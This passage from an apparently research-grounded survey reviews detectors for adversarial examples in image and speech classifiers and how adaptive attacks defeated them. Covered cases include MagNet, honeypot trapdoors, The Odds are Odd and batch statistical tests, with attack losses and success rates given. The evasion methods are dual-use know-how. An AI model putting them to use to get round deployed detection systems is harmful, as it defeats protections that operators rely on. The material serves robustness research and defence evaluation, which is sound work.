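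Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to beat their own detector. They added a penalty to keep the variance of these coefficients within one standard deviation of the average for ordinary images. Their search for adversarial images found none for MNIST and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images.

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference on MNIST and looked for its cause. The digits are centered in a larger frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. Dividing by such a small spread turns a faintly grey border pixel into an enormous coefficient. This probably explains why Hendrycks and Gimpel found every fast-gradient digit more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average. An attacker who leaves the border unchanged would avoid producing these enormous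 coefficients.

CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and those altered by their attack. They also evaded the detector on MNIST by changing a picture only along its highest-ranked components, which leaves unchanged the coefficients that the detector checks.

Bhagoji and colleagues had the related idea of training a classifier on only the highest-ranked components, so that an attacker could not use the rest. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such networks on MNIST. The best kept 25 components and was nearly three times as hard to attack as the same kind of network with all 784. But these were simple fully connected networks, and an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was both more accurate and harder to attack. When Carlini and Wagner used the same convolutional architecture throughout, dropping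 components made no difference.

Li and Li applied principal components to the classifier's inner layers. Their system chains small detectors, one per layer, and accepts a picture only if every detector accepts it. Against an older attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the first detector had caught 80% of attacked pictures with no false positives. Against the stronger attack on MNIST, it caught 62% and wrongly rejected 37% of ordinary digits. False rejections accumulate along the chain, so five independent detectors that each reject 37% of ordinary inputs would together reject 90%. Without any adaptive attack, the full chain rejected 92% of ordinary pictures on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

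### Statistical tests on whole batches

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a test that compares a batch of suspicious inputs with a batch of ordinary ones. It measures the distance between the two batches, shuffles them together many times, and checks how often a random split gives a distance as large. For images of digits altered with the fast gradient method, 50 images were enough for reliable detection. The test cannot identify which images in a batch were altered, and they found that it weakened when the attacker mixed in ordinary images.

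There was a theoretical reason to expect the test to work. The argument was that if adversarial examples followed the same distribution as the training data, the classifier would get them right. The distributions must therefore differ, and a consistent test will detect any difference if it has enough samples. But the argument doesn't limit how many samples the test might need. Carlini and Wagner's attack went undetected in batches of 100 digits, and on CIFAR-10 the test failed to detect it even with all 10,000 test images.

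### Kernel density

The remaining scores are closer to confidence, because they are meant to measure how far to trust a particular answer. Attackers could easily imitate confidence itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a score for how far the softmax output is from equal probabilities, and designed their attack to keep that score within one standard deviation of its ordinary average. The attack still succeeded on 83% of CIFAR-10 pictures, though the average L2 change rose from 0.43 to 1.38.

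Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, looked for better evidence than the softmax output. Their first score, kernel density, measures how closely an input resembles training pictures of the class that the classifier has chosen. It works in four steps:

1. Record the activations of the network's last hidden layer for the input.
2. Measure the squared distance from these to the activations of each training picture in the predicted class.
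3. Divide each squared distance by the square of a chosen width, and take the exponential of minus the result.
4. Average the results over those training pictures.

A training picture with activations identical to the input's contributes 1 to the average. One that is one width away contributes 0.37, and one that is three widths away contributes about 0.0001. If the average is low, the input has few near neighbours in its supposed class, so the detector rejects it.

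Feinman and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that changes as few pixels as possible. Density, the detector's measure of how typical a picture is, fell in 92.4% of cases, as they had hoped. When Carlini and Wagner used the version that minimises L2 distance, 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the originals, so they did not need an adaptive attack.

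The two teams used different networks and different attacks, and neither paper isolates the cause of the reversal. Feinman and colleagues changed their pictures by an average L2 distance of 2.70, about sixteen times what the L2 attack needed on Carlini and Wagner's undefended network. Evidently, though, not all adversarial examples have low density.

Kernel density did much better on MNIST. It detected the basic attack, and an attacker who knew about the detector had to raise the distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, the largest increase on MNIST for any of the ten detectors. People begin to notice changes of that size. Carlini and Wagner think the score works there because it amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and earlier work had found a closely related method effective on MNIST.

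### Dropout uncertainty and blurring

Feinman and colleagues' second score, described earlier, uses dropout, which switches off random units and which engineers normally use only during training. The uncertainty is the average squared length of the output vectors over many runs, minus the squared length of their average.

If a two-class network gives (0.9, 0.1) on both of two runs, the average squared length and the squared length of the average output are both 0.82, so the uncertainty is zero. If the second run gives (0.1, 0.9) instead, the average squared length is still 0.82, but the average output is (0.5, 0.5), with squared length 0.5, so the uncertainty is 0.32. The uncertainty can therefore be above zero even when the network is confident on every run, if its answer depends on which units happen to be on.

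This score was the hardest of the ten to beat. It detected 75% of the basic attack's images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still detected 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and they reached 98% success only with the better loss described earlier. That attack required a distortion of 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the distortion rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still could not see the change.

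A failed attack is good evidence of robustness only if the search for adversarial examples was thorough. Hendrycks and Gimpel's failure to find a single adversarial digit looked like stronger evidence than a 60% detection rate, but it turned out to be weaker.

Carlini and Wagner considered dropout uncertainty the only detector of the ten they had not completely broken. The attacker does not know which units dropout will turn off, so the altered picture has to work for almost any combination of them. That makes attacking a known network nearly as hard as attacking an unknown one. They thought randomisation was the most promising direction for later work, particularly if someone could stop attacks from carrying over between networks.

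The tenth detector, also from Li and Li, blurs the picture by averaging each 3-by-3 block of pixels before classifying it. On MNIST, the blur stopped 80% of the basic attack's pictures from fooling the classifier. But a convolutional layer can do the same averaging, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as the network's first layer and attacked the combined network. This attack needed no more distortion than the basic one.

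### Detectors that the attacker cannot see

Carlini and Wagner tested whether keeping a detector's parameters secret would protect it. They had the attacker train a substitute detector, usually giving the attacker one half of the training data and the defender the other.

| Detector | Success against the unseen copy | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, MNIST | 98% | Distortion of 5.3, against 5.1 with no detector |
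| Network on inner layers | 84%, or 98% with more confident attacks | 28% more distortion for the higher rate |
| Kernel density, MNIST | Same as with full knowledge | None, though the attacker had only 5% of the training data |
| Dropout uncertainty, MNIST | 90%, or 98% with more distortion | 4.23 instead of 3.68 for the higher rate |

Secrecy forces attackers to use larger distortions, mostly because they don't know the classifier. On MNIST with no detector, a transferable attack needed a distortion of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a direct attack. Adding a hidden extra-class detector raised the required distortion by only 4%.

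*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) was a more deliberate attempt to use secrecy. It uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. An autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures should reproduce them well and strange ones badly, so MagNet rejects any picture with a large reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10 it also rejects a picture if the classifier's probabilities for the picture and for its reconstruction differ too much. The classifier then labels the reconstruction of any picture that passes, in the hope that small malicious changes have disappeared.

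MagNet failed against an attacker with full knowledge, as Meng and Chen had expected. As a defense, they proposed training many autoencoders and choosing one at random for each use. In their test, the attacker targeted one of eight autoencoders, and the system kept an accuracy of just over 80% on CIFAR-10. That figure mostly reflects the one-in-eight chance of picking the targeted autoencoder. Accuracy was about zero with that autoencoder and about 92% with the others, and seven-eighths of 92% is 81%. The attacker did not try to fool several autoencoders at once. Meng and Chen also removed the detectors while generating the attacks, because their attack could handle only one network.

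Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran the missing attack on MagNet. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for pictures that fooled the classifier and passed the detectors with all 32 at once. To leave a margin for error, they set their practice detectors to reject 1% of ordinary pictures, whereas the real ones rejected 0.1%. A MagNet whose parameters the attack had never used failed on 99% of the resulting MNIST pictures and 100% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Average distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

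A random choice among similar autoencoders gave little protection, because a picture that fools 32 of them tends to fool another one too. Meng and Chen had written that they could not rule out weak attacks as the reason for their good results.

### Combining weak detectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested that an attacker could game any single narrow measure but might struggle against several at once. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three combinations, using up to 100 test pictures from each data set.

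The first combination was feature squeezing, which classifies the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the input if the resulting probabilities differ too much. Its developers had reported over 99% detection accuracy on MNIST against the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. Warren He and colleagues evaded it on every picture. On MNIST, the average distortion was 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone and 1.38 with no defence, so combining the two methods helped somewhat.

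On CIFAR-10, beating the combined detector took a distortion of 0.601, compared with 0.945 for colour reduction alone, so the combination appeared weaker than one of its parts. The most likely reason is that the search against colour reduction was poor, since a picture that beats the combined detector will nearly always beat colour reduction too. The successful attack pictures also had a lower average suspicion score than the originals (0.168 against 0.225), so a threshold strict enough to reject them would have rejected many ordinary pictures first.

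The second combination was a set of classifiers that vote. One covers all ten digits, and the others specialise in groups of digits that classifiers tend to confuse under attack. The share of votes for the winning class serves as a confidence score, and a low share suggests an attack. He and colleagues included every relevant classifier in the attack's loss function and got unanimous votes for the wrong digit on every test picture. The attack needed an average distortion of 2.50, which is 81% more than against a single network.

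For the third test, He and colleagues combined three CIFAR-10 detectors that, unlike the parts of those two systems, were not designed to work together: Gong's separate network, Metzen's network on the classifier's inner layers, and kernel density. The combined system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The average distortion of the attack images rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three.

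They suspected that the detectors shared many blind spots, so they attacked each one separately and tried the pictures on the other two.

| Attack made against | Also fools Gong's network | Also fools Metzen's network | Also fools kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's network | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's network | 51% | – | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | – |

Kernel density added almost nothing to the other two detectors, which fits its poor record on CIFAR-10. The combined weakness of the two networks is harder to explain by shared blind spots, since an attack on one fooled the other only about half the time. An attacker who optimised against all three detectors together still fooled them with tiny changes to the pictures. A combination of detectors can therefore be weak even when attacks often fail to transfer between them.

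### Versions that the retests left out

A successful attack proves that one detector fails, but no number of successful attacks can prove that every possible detector would. Carlini and Wagner accordingly concluded only that nobody yet knew of an intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary pictures. Their results also don't cover stronger versions of two of the detectors.

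Metzen and colleagues had already tested their detector against an attacker who adapts. At each step, the attack combined the signs of the classifier's and detector's gradients using a fixed weight. It could change each colour value by at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. For some weights, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 30% while the detector did little better than guessing.

They then trained a new detector against this attacker, generating fresh attacks for each batch of pictures and choosing the weight at random. It distinguished successful attacks from ordinary pictures with over 70% accuracy, whatever weight the attacker used. Carlini and Wagner describe retesting only the ordinary version, so they neither broke the hardened one nor confirmed that it works.

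This result is weak evidence that the detector is robust. An accuracy of 70% could mean catching 70% of attacks while rejecting 30% of ordinary pictures, which few users would accept. The attack also used a weighted sum with a fixed weight, a method that often misses adversarial examples. Metzen and colleagues suggested that their training might make the remaining weak spots irregular and hard for gradient attacks to find. If so, part of the detector's score might come from the attack's failure to find them.

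The other omission is that Carlini and Wagner attacked kernel density and dropout uncertainty only one at a time, although Feinman and colleagues had proposed using them together. The original results gave a reason to combine them. When an attack on CIFAR-10 continued well past misclassification, uncertainty rose in only 4% of pictures, but density fell in 99%. A simple model that used both scores detected this attack with an AUROC of 0.95, and all the attacks together with an AUROC of 0.86.

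The pair looked less promising in a later comparison, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), which tested it with a wider range of standard attacks. On three sets of colour pictures, it easily caught PGD under the L∞ norm and a similar iterative attack, but did only moderately well or poorly on the others. It also did badly against attacks that do not use the network's gradients. An attacker could therefore sometimes get past the two scores without targeting them.

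A larger gap is that none of these classifiers had learned to label attacked pictures correctly. They mislabeled almost every attacked picture that the detectors missed, so the detectors had to catch nearly every attack on their own.

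## Outside retests of detectors whose authors had tried adaptive attacks

By 2019, most researchers who proposed a detector also tried to break it. Outsiders who retested these detectors had a harder job than Carlini and Wagner did in 2017, because they had to work out why the researchers' own attacks had failed.

Tramèr and colleagues took their thirteen defences from papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. They chose defences that illustrate different ideas and reported every result, so the list is not limited to the ones they broke. They offered to share their code or attacked pictures with the original authors. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied, and all confirmed the results.

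### Stability under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector on the observation that random noise tends to push an adversarial example back towards its true class. The detector makes many noisy copies of an input and checks whether any other class gains on the predicted one. If the classifier predicts class y, the score for another class i is

score_i = average of [z_i(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)] + [z_y(x) − z_i(x)]

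where z(x) is the list of logits for x and δ is the noise. The detector rejects the input if any class's score exceeds the threshold for that pair of classes.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the first term is high when noise makes the classifier prefer class i, and the second is high when the classifier is very confident in y without noise. The invented logits below show how the two terms catch standard attacks, assuming a threshold of 1. For each attacked picture, i is the true class.

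| Input | Logits of y and i | Average logits with noise | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 8 and 2 | 7.8 and 2.1 | −5.7 | 6 | 0.3 |
| PGD attack | 30 and 4 | 20 and 9 | −11 | 26 | 15 |
| Attack that makes the smallest change | 6.1 and 6 | 5 and 7 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Attack that copies ordinary logits | 8 and 2 | 7.7 and 2.2 | −5.5 | 6 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues' detector caught 99.1% of plain PGD attacks and rejected only 0.2% of clean images. To simulate an attacker who knew about the detector, they averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, a method taken from Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout uncertainty. The detector still caught 71.4% of attacks while rejecting 4.5% of clean images, whereas the dropout detector had caught only 2% of attacks.

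The attack method was unsuited to the new detector. It lowers the first term of Roth and colleagues' score, but the overconfident predictions PGD produces still raise the second term.

Tramèr and colleagues used logit matching, which alters a picture so that its logits match those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector caught 17% of these attacks when it used one kind of noise. It caught 10% when it used ten kinds, because it needed looser thresholds to keep the same false positive rate. When they averaged the logit-matching loss over noise, the detector caught 0% of the attacks, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time.

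Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found a very similar attack. Their attack copies the average logits of the target class, with and without noise. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught at most 2.2% of these attacks. They also ran an attack much like Roth and colleagues' own on the same network, and the detector caught 49% to 88% of those, depending on the noise level. The choice of loss therefore explains most of the difference.

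They then tried to repair the detector by replacing its formula with a small neural network that takes the same logits as input. After training on the new attack, the network caught 62.7% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. When the attacker also targeted the network, it caught 1.7%. They next alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it, but the final version caught only 2.9%.

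Hosseini and colleagues concluded that the statistics of logits cannot reveal adversarial examples. Their experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because they retrained only the detector. The classifier had no adversarial training, so the attacker could still change its logits almost freely.

### A generative classifier

The classifier in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) scores a picture against each class in turn. For each class, one network turns the picture into ten random codes, and two others turn each code back into a picture and a label. The class's logit depends on four terms, including how well the rebuilt picture and label match the original picture and the class. The detector compares the softmax probabilities with their average for training pictures of the predicted class, and rejects the input if they differ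 too much.

Standard attacks did badly against this system, but Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks were flawed. Even with an L∞ budget of 0.5 on MNIST, the attacks had not reduced accuracy to zero, which is one of the warning signs described earlier.

The retest began with a crude attack that tried thousands of random changes, which reduced accuracy on MNIST below 50%. The classifier's own randomness caused the drop. It misclassified the same clean digit 5% to 10% of the time when given it repeatedly, so an attacker could succeed just by resubmitting a picture until the classifier made a mistake.

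To build a more reliable attack, the team looked at the four terms separately and found that only the label term varied much between classes. They ran PGD on that term alone, averaging over 100 random codes instead of 10, and accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although they had not designed the attack to evade the detector, it caught only 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

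Minimising the detector's score directly was slow and didn't work, but feature matching did. On CIFAR-10, the system passes each picture through part of a standard network called VGG, and the rest of the system depends on the resulting features. Matching those features got past both the classifier and the detector 100% of the time. On MNIST, each attacked picture worked about 90% of the time, and fixing the random codes raised this to 100%.

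### Two opposed checks

The two-check detector described earlier comes from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019). It rejects a picture if random noise changes the classifier's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the picture's label.

Ordinary pictures pass both checks because they lie close to a decision boundary, but only in a few directions that random noise is unlikely to hit. An adversarial example that barely crosses the boundary fails the noise check. If the attacker pushes it further past the boundary to make it stable under noise, it should fail the step check.

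Yu and colleagues observed what they called a fundamental trade-off for the attacker on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. After about 100 steps of an attack aimed at the noise check, attacked pictures were about as stable as ordinary ones. At about the same point, changing their labels began to take more steps. By step 400 of the attack, the typical step counts for attacked and ordinary pictures hardly overlapped.

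Their strongest adaptive attack added terms for both checks to the usual loss. On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 49% of attacks, compared with the 0% they reported for earlier detectors, but it also wrongly rejected 20% of ordinary pictures.

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could reduce all four terms of that loss at once, especially since most had no weights to balance them. The attack's code also lacked PGD's usual sign operation. The detector used the same code to count steps, which made the count a poor measure of distance to the boundary. They thought standard PGD would probably have made a better detector.

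They first tried 1,000 points on the line between the original picture and a very confident adversarial example. This sometimes failed because the right point could lie less than a ten-thousandth of the way along the line. The binary search described earlier was more reliable. It reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks. The original attack did face the trade-off, but some points still satisfied both checks.

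### Speech recognition

One detector in the group, proposed by Yang and colleagues, checks speech by transcribing the start of a recording separately and comparing the result with the start of the full transcript. The two should match for ordinary speech, and the researchers hoped they would differ for an attacked recording.

The authors tried three adaptive attacks, one of which was close to what Tramèr and colleagues would have done. But that attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording, so it must have had an error. The attack code was not public, and Tramèr's team could not find the exact error.

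They wrote a simpler version of the attack that makes the whole recording be transcribed as the attacker's phrase and its opening as the start of that phrase. The detector chose the length of the opening at random, so they attacked three lengths at once. The attack succeeded every time, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 sound levels, compared with 41 without the detector.

### One detector per class

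In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) trained a separate detector for each class. The cat detector, for example, learns to score cats high and everything else low, including dog pictures that an attacker has altered to raise their cat score. The researchers said the method guaranteed performance against attackers with a limited budget, but its training relied on projected gradient descent (PGD) to find the worst cases, and PGD can miss them.

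They used the detectors in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and that class's detector accepts or rejects the picture. The generative version picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the picture if that score is too low.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to hold because it was simple and its authors had attacked it with a loss designed for it. But the loss was flawed in both versions. In the integrated version, once the classifier had given a wrong answer, the attack raised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes, even if the classifier had chosen a different one. If the classifier says "cat", raising the truck detector's score doesn't help get the picture accepted. The loss for the generative version was inconsistent in the way described earlier.

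The new attack targeted one wrong class at a time. At a false positive rate of 5% and an L∞ budget of 8/255, it reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for the integrated version and from 55% to 37% for the generative version.

The integrated version's remaining 11% robustness shows that adaptive attacks do not completely defeat every detector. Nearly all of it must come from the detectors, because the version uses a standard classifier, which has almost no robustness of its own. These detectors may have held up better than Hosseini and colleagues' retrained detector because they examine the picture directly, while that detector saw only the logits of an easily manipulated classifier.

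This result does not show that adding a detector is better than making the classifier robust. Adversarial training beats even the generative version's 37%, and does so without rejecting any inputs. In another of their retests, Tramèr and colleagues put adversarial training at over 40% for a common network with the same budget.

Training all the detectors on attacked pictures might also improve the method, as Tramèr and colleagues suggested. The current training makes detectors for the wrong classes resist attack, but it doesn't teach the true class's detector to recognise an altered picture.

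### Honeypots

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, tried to control which adversarial examples an attacker finds. They add a small pattern to some training pictures and label them with a chosen class, so the network learns to predict that class whenever it sees the pattern. Attacks that follow gradients should tend to find this easy shortcut, called a trapdoor or honeypot.

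The defender records φ, the average activations that the pattern produces in an inner layer. If h(x) is the list of activations for input x, the detector rejects x when

h(x)·φ / (‖h(x)‖ ‖φ‖) > τ.

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. With a trapdoor for every class, the detector caught at least 94% of attacks of each of six standard kinds, at a false positive rate of 5%.

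Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the trapdoors. In several of these tests, the attacker built a copy of the network without trapdoors and attacked the copy. At most 6.7% of the resulting pictures fooled the protected network. But this only shows that attacks on the copy transfer badly to the protected network. An attacker who has the protected network can search it directly for adversarial examples that don't resemble φ.

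Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the defense by optimizing a weighted sum of the classification loss and the similarity to φ. This reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, from a low of 0.97 in the original tests against earlier attacks. The defenders had tried the same loss without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. The weight may have mattered, since he found that 8 worked while 5 was too small and 10 too large.

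He then switched between the two goals, using an early form of orthogonal gradient descent. The AUROC fell to 0.02, and the detector caught no attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. The work took two and a half hours, which he recorded on screen. Keeping φ secret did not help, because if standard attacks do fall into the trapdoor, an attacker can closely approximate φ by averaging the activations those attacks produce.

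Shan and colleagues added these attacks to the final version of their paper and accepted that the attacks broke the basic defence. They also tested a version in which the detector compares only a random sample of the activations. On MNIST, an attacker who knew φ succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic defence and about 40% when the detector used 5% of the activations. They called these results preliminary and said that both the defence and the attacks needed much more work. Carlini did not test the sampling version.

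Bryniarski and colleagues tested honeypots with random sampling, using the defenders' trained CIFAR-10 models. Their attack succeeded 100% of the time at a 5% false positive rate, even with a perturbation budget of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defenders confirmed that the attacked pictures evaded their detector. Random sampling did not stop this attack, though it had seemed to help against a weaker one on MNIST.

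### Dense layers, wavelets and pixel statistics

Bryniarski and colleagues also broke three other detectors:

- Dense-layer analysis trains a second network to recognise attacks from the activations of the classifier's fully connected layers, much as Metzen and colleagues' detector did with inner layers.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector runs a second classifier on a version of the picture that has passed through a wavelet transform, which separates coarse and fine detail. It rejects the picture if the two classifiers' outputs differ too much.
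- The steganalysis detector borrows from methods for finding messages hidden in pictures. It measures how the differences between neighbouring pixels depend on one another, and passes these statistics to a classifier.

All the attacks in the table targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any mistake. Where the team tried both selective and orthogonal gradient descent, the table shows the better result.

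| Detector | Attack success in the original paper | New success, 5% false positives, budget 0.01 | New success, 50% false positives, budget 0.01 | New success, 50% false positives, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 100% | 93% | 92% |
| Dense-layer analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 44% | 87% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% | 93% | 77% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 54% | 62% |

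The attack succeeded every time against all four detectors at a false positive rate of 5% and a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

In the columns for 50% false positives, the detector rejects half of all unattacked pictures, so even attacked pictures that looked completely ordinary to it would get through only about half the time. The 54% for steganalysis is therefore what an attack should achieve if its pictures look almost completely ordinary to the detector. The attackers found it hard to make a picture look less suspicious to this detector than the original had. The 93% for honeypots means that most attacked pictures looked more ordinary to the detector than a typical unattacked picture did.

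How much an attack's success rate rises in a retest does not always show how flawed the earlier adaptive test was. The developers of dense-layer analysis had tested it against five leading attacks, but Bryniarski and colleagues do not describe those attacks as targeting the detector. Some of the rise from 13% to 83% may come from including the detector in the attack. The developers confirmed the new result.

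The evidence against the steganalysis detector is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a rebuilt version. The original code was in another programming language and used a group of simple classifiers with no useful gradient. The researchers replaced these classifiers with a three-layer neural network and tested only the simpler of the original paper's two sets of pixel statistics. They showed that an attacker can imitate those statistics well enough to fool a neural network, but they did not test the original final classifier.

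### One attack for many statistical detectors

The attacks so far mostly required studying each detector separately. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) looked for an attack that would work on many detectors without changes. Many detectors assume that attacked pictures produce unusual activations somewhere in the network, so the attack tries to make the activations look ordinary in every layer.

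It alters 250 pictures at once and compares them with a guide set of ordinary pictures from the target classes. In each layer, it measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two batches that is small when pictures are about as similar across the batches as within them. The attack uses PGD to minimise

γ × (sum of MMD over all layers) + (sum of classification losses over all pictures).

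The weight γ sets how much the attack favours evading the detector over changing the classifier's answer. With γ at 32, the classifier put 97% of the attacked pictures in their target class. Raising γ to 128 made the pictures even harder to detect, but reduced that share to 58%.

The attack had to target every layer to evade detection. Attacking the fifth layer alone reduced detection there to 3%, but a detector on the fourteenth layer still caught every batch. Feature matching can make each picture look ordinary on its own, but detectors that compared batches of 100 pictures still caught over 60% of the batches at most layers.

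One of the targets was SAMMD, a batch detector whose makers had tested it against an adaptive attack and called it secure. It caught every batch of 50 pictures that standard attacks had altered. Against the new attack, it caught only 6% of batches of 300 pictures, about the same as its false positive rate.

Kaya and colleagues ran the same attack on four detectors that check one picture at a time. The table shows the percentage of ordinary pictures each detector had to reject to catch 95% of attacks. A detector that guessed at random would have to reject 95% of them.

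| Detector | False positives against PGD | False positives against the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender, which models the activations typical of each class | 34% | 92% |
| The Odds are Odd | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA, which compares an input's nearest neighbours in several layers | 83% | 90% |

None of these detectors would be usable at that setting, but the attack did not remove every sign of tampering. A second measure considered only false positive rates below 20%, and guessing would score 0.5 on it. Kernel density scored 0.53, but the detector from *The Odds are Odd* still scored 0.65. The attacks designed for that detector had worked better, reducing detection to nearly zero. The JTLA result adds little, because JTLA had already done badly against ordinary PGD.

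A defender with enough examples can still detect the attack. When SAMMD had 1,000 attacked pictures for tuning and 1,000 more for testing, it caught the batch 78% of the time, with about 4% false positives. Kaya and colleagues doubted that a real defender would have so many examples. The attack was also easier to detect when the attacker had to develop it on a different network. In one such test, 46% of the attacked pictures fooled the target, and detection at the best layer caught 84% of batches of 100.

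Adversarially training the classifier made it much harder for the attack to cause mistakes and to hide them. With a budget of 0.03, only 42% of the attacked pictures changed the classifier's answer, and SAMMD caught 37% of batches of 300. Raising the budget to 0.07 increased both rates, to 82% and 46%.

### Retests since 2022

Outside retests of detectors seem rare after 2022. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a "persistent cycle" in which adaptive attacks break new defences, but the retests it cites date from 2017, 2018 and 2020. Newer tests of existing detectors often come from researchers proposing a rival detector, who have less reason than an outsider to attack their own design hard.

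*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), for example, compares a new detector with the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10. An adaptive attack modified pictures that the detectors had caught, trying to get them past detection. It succeeded for 25.7% of them against the Mahalanobis detector and 16.5% against the new one. In the later Mahalanobis experiment described above, adding a small penalty to the attack's loss reduced detection to zero. The settings differed, but the contrast suggests that the 2023 attack was weak and that the 16.5% result is poor evidence of how well the new detector would withstand a stronger one.

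*AdvQDet* (2024) retests Blacklight and PIHA, two detectors that check a classifier's query history for the series of similar pictures an attacker submits when searching without gradients. An adaptive attack called OARS tries to evade such detectors by adjusting its step size and resampling. It succeeded between 37% and 100% of the time against these two, and 0% of the time against the new detector that the paper proposes. Because these results concern patterns across many queries, they are weak evidence about detectors that score each input on its own.

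Authors still do most of the adaptive testing themselves. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, ends its evaluation with attacks on the classifier and detector together.

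## Authors' tests of a second confidence score trained with a robust classifier

Most of the detectors in the outside retests were paired with classifiers that had almost no robustness. A detector paired with an adversarially trained classifier has less to detect, because it only has to find the attacked images that the classifier gets wrong. Several groups have trained a confidence score together with such a classifier and then attacked the pair.

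### True confidence

Pang and colleagues start from true confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A deployed system can't compute it because the correct label is unknown. True confidence equals ordinary confidence, the probability given to the chosen class, when the classifier is right, but it can be much lower when the classifier is wrong. If the classifier labels an attacked image of a cat as a dog with probability 0.95, its confidence is 0.95 and its true confidence is at most 0.05.

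Pang and colleagues also ran the rejection test described earlier, which allowed at most 5% of correct answers to be rejected, on a system that could look up the correct label. The last two columns show each system's accuracy on the pictures it accepted.

| CIFAR-10 network | Pictures | No rejection | Rejecting by confidence | Rejecting by true confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 95.36% | 98.40% | 100% |
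| Standard | Ten steps of PGD | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained | Clean | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| Adversarially trained | Ten steps of PGD | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

The 100% for the standard network under attack is less useful than it looks. That network classified only about 22 of 10,000 attacked pictures correctly, and even a perfect second score can only reject wrong answers, not correct them, so the system would reject almost every picture. The adversarially trained network gives many more right answers. For that network, a better score could gain at most the difference between 57.23% and 88.75%.

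If the system first rejects every input whose confidence is one half or less, a true-confidence cut-off of one half perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones among the remaining inputs. When an answer is right, its true confidence equals its confidence, so it is above one half. When an answer is wrong, the correct label's probability is at most 1 minus the confidence, so true confidence is below one half. This holds whether or not an attacker caused the mistakes. Pang and colleagues call this property separability.

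### The learned multiplier

A working system doesn't know the correct label, so Pang and colleagues train a substitute, which they call rectified confidence:

rectified confidence = confidence × A(x)

A(x) is a multiplier between 0 and 1. Ideally, it equals true confidence divided by confidence, which is 1 when the classifier is right and less than 1 when it is wrong.

A small two-layer network computes the multiplier from the classifier's final features. It trains together with the classifier on attacked pictures, with an extra loss that penalises any gap between rectified and true confidence. The network adds about 4 seconds to a training pass of 316 seconds. In the main version, the training attack targets only the classifier, though Pang and colleagues mention that it could also target the multiplier.

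Their theorem extends separability to a multiplier that is only roughly right. Pick a number ξ of at least 0 and less than 1, and say that the multiplier has error ξ at an input if it is within ξ/2 of its ideal value there. (A second version of the condition limits the ratio of the two values instead.) Now take one input that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong. If both have confidence above 1/(2 − ξ), and the multiplier has error ξ at both, then

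rectified confidence of the right answer > 1/2 > rectified confidence of the wrong answer.

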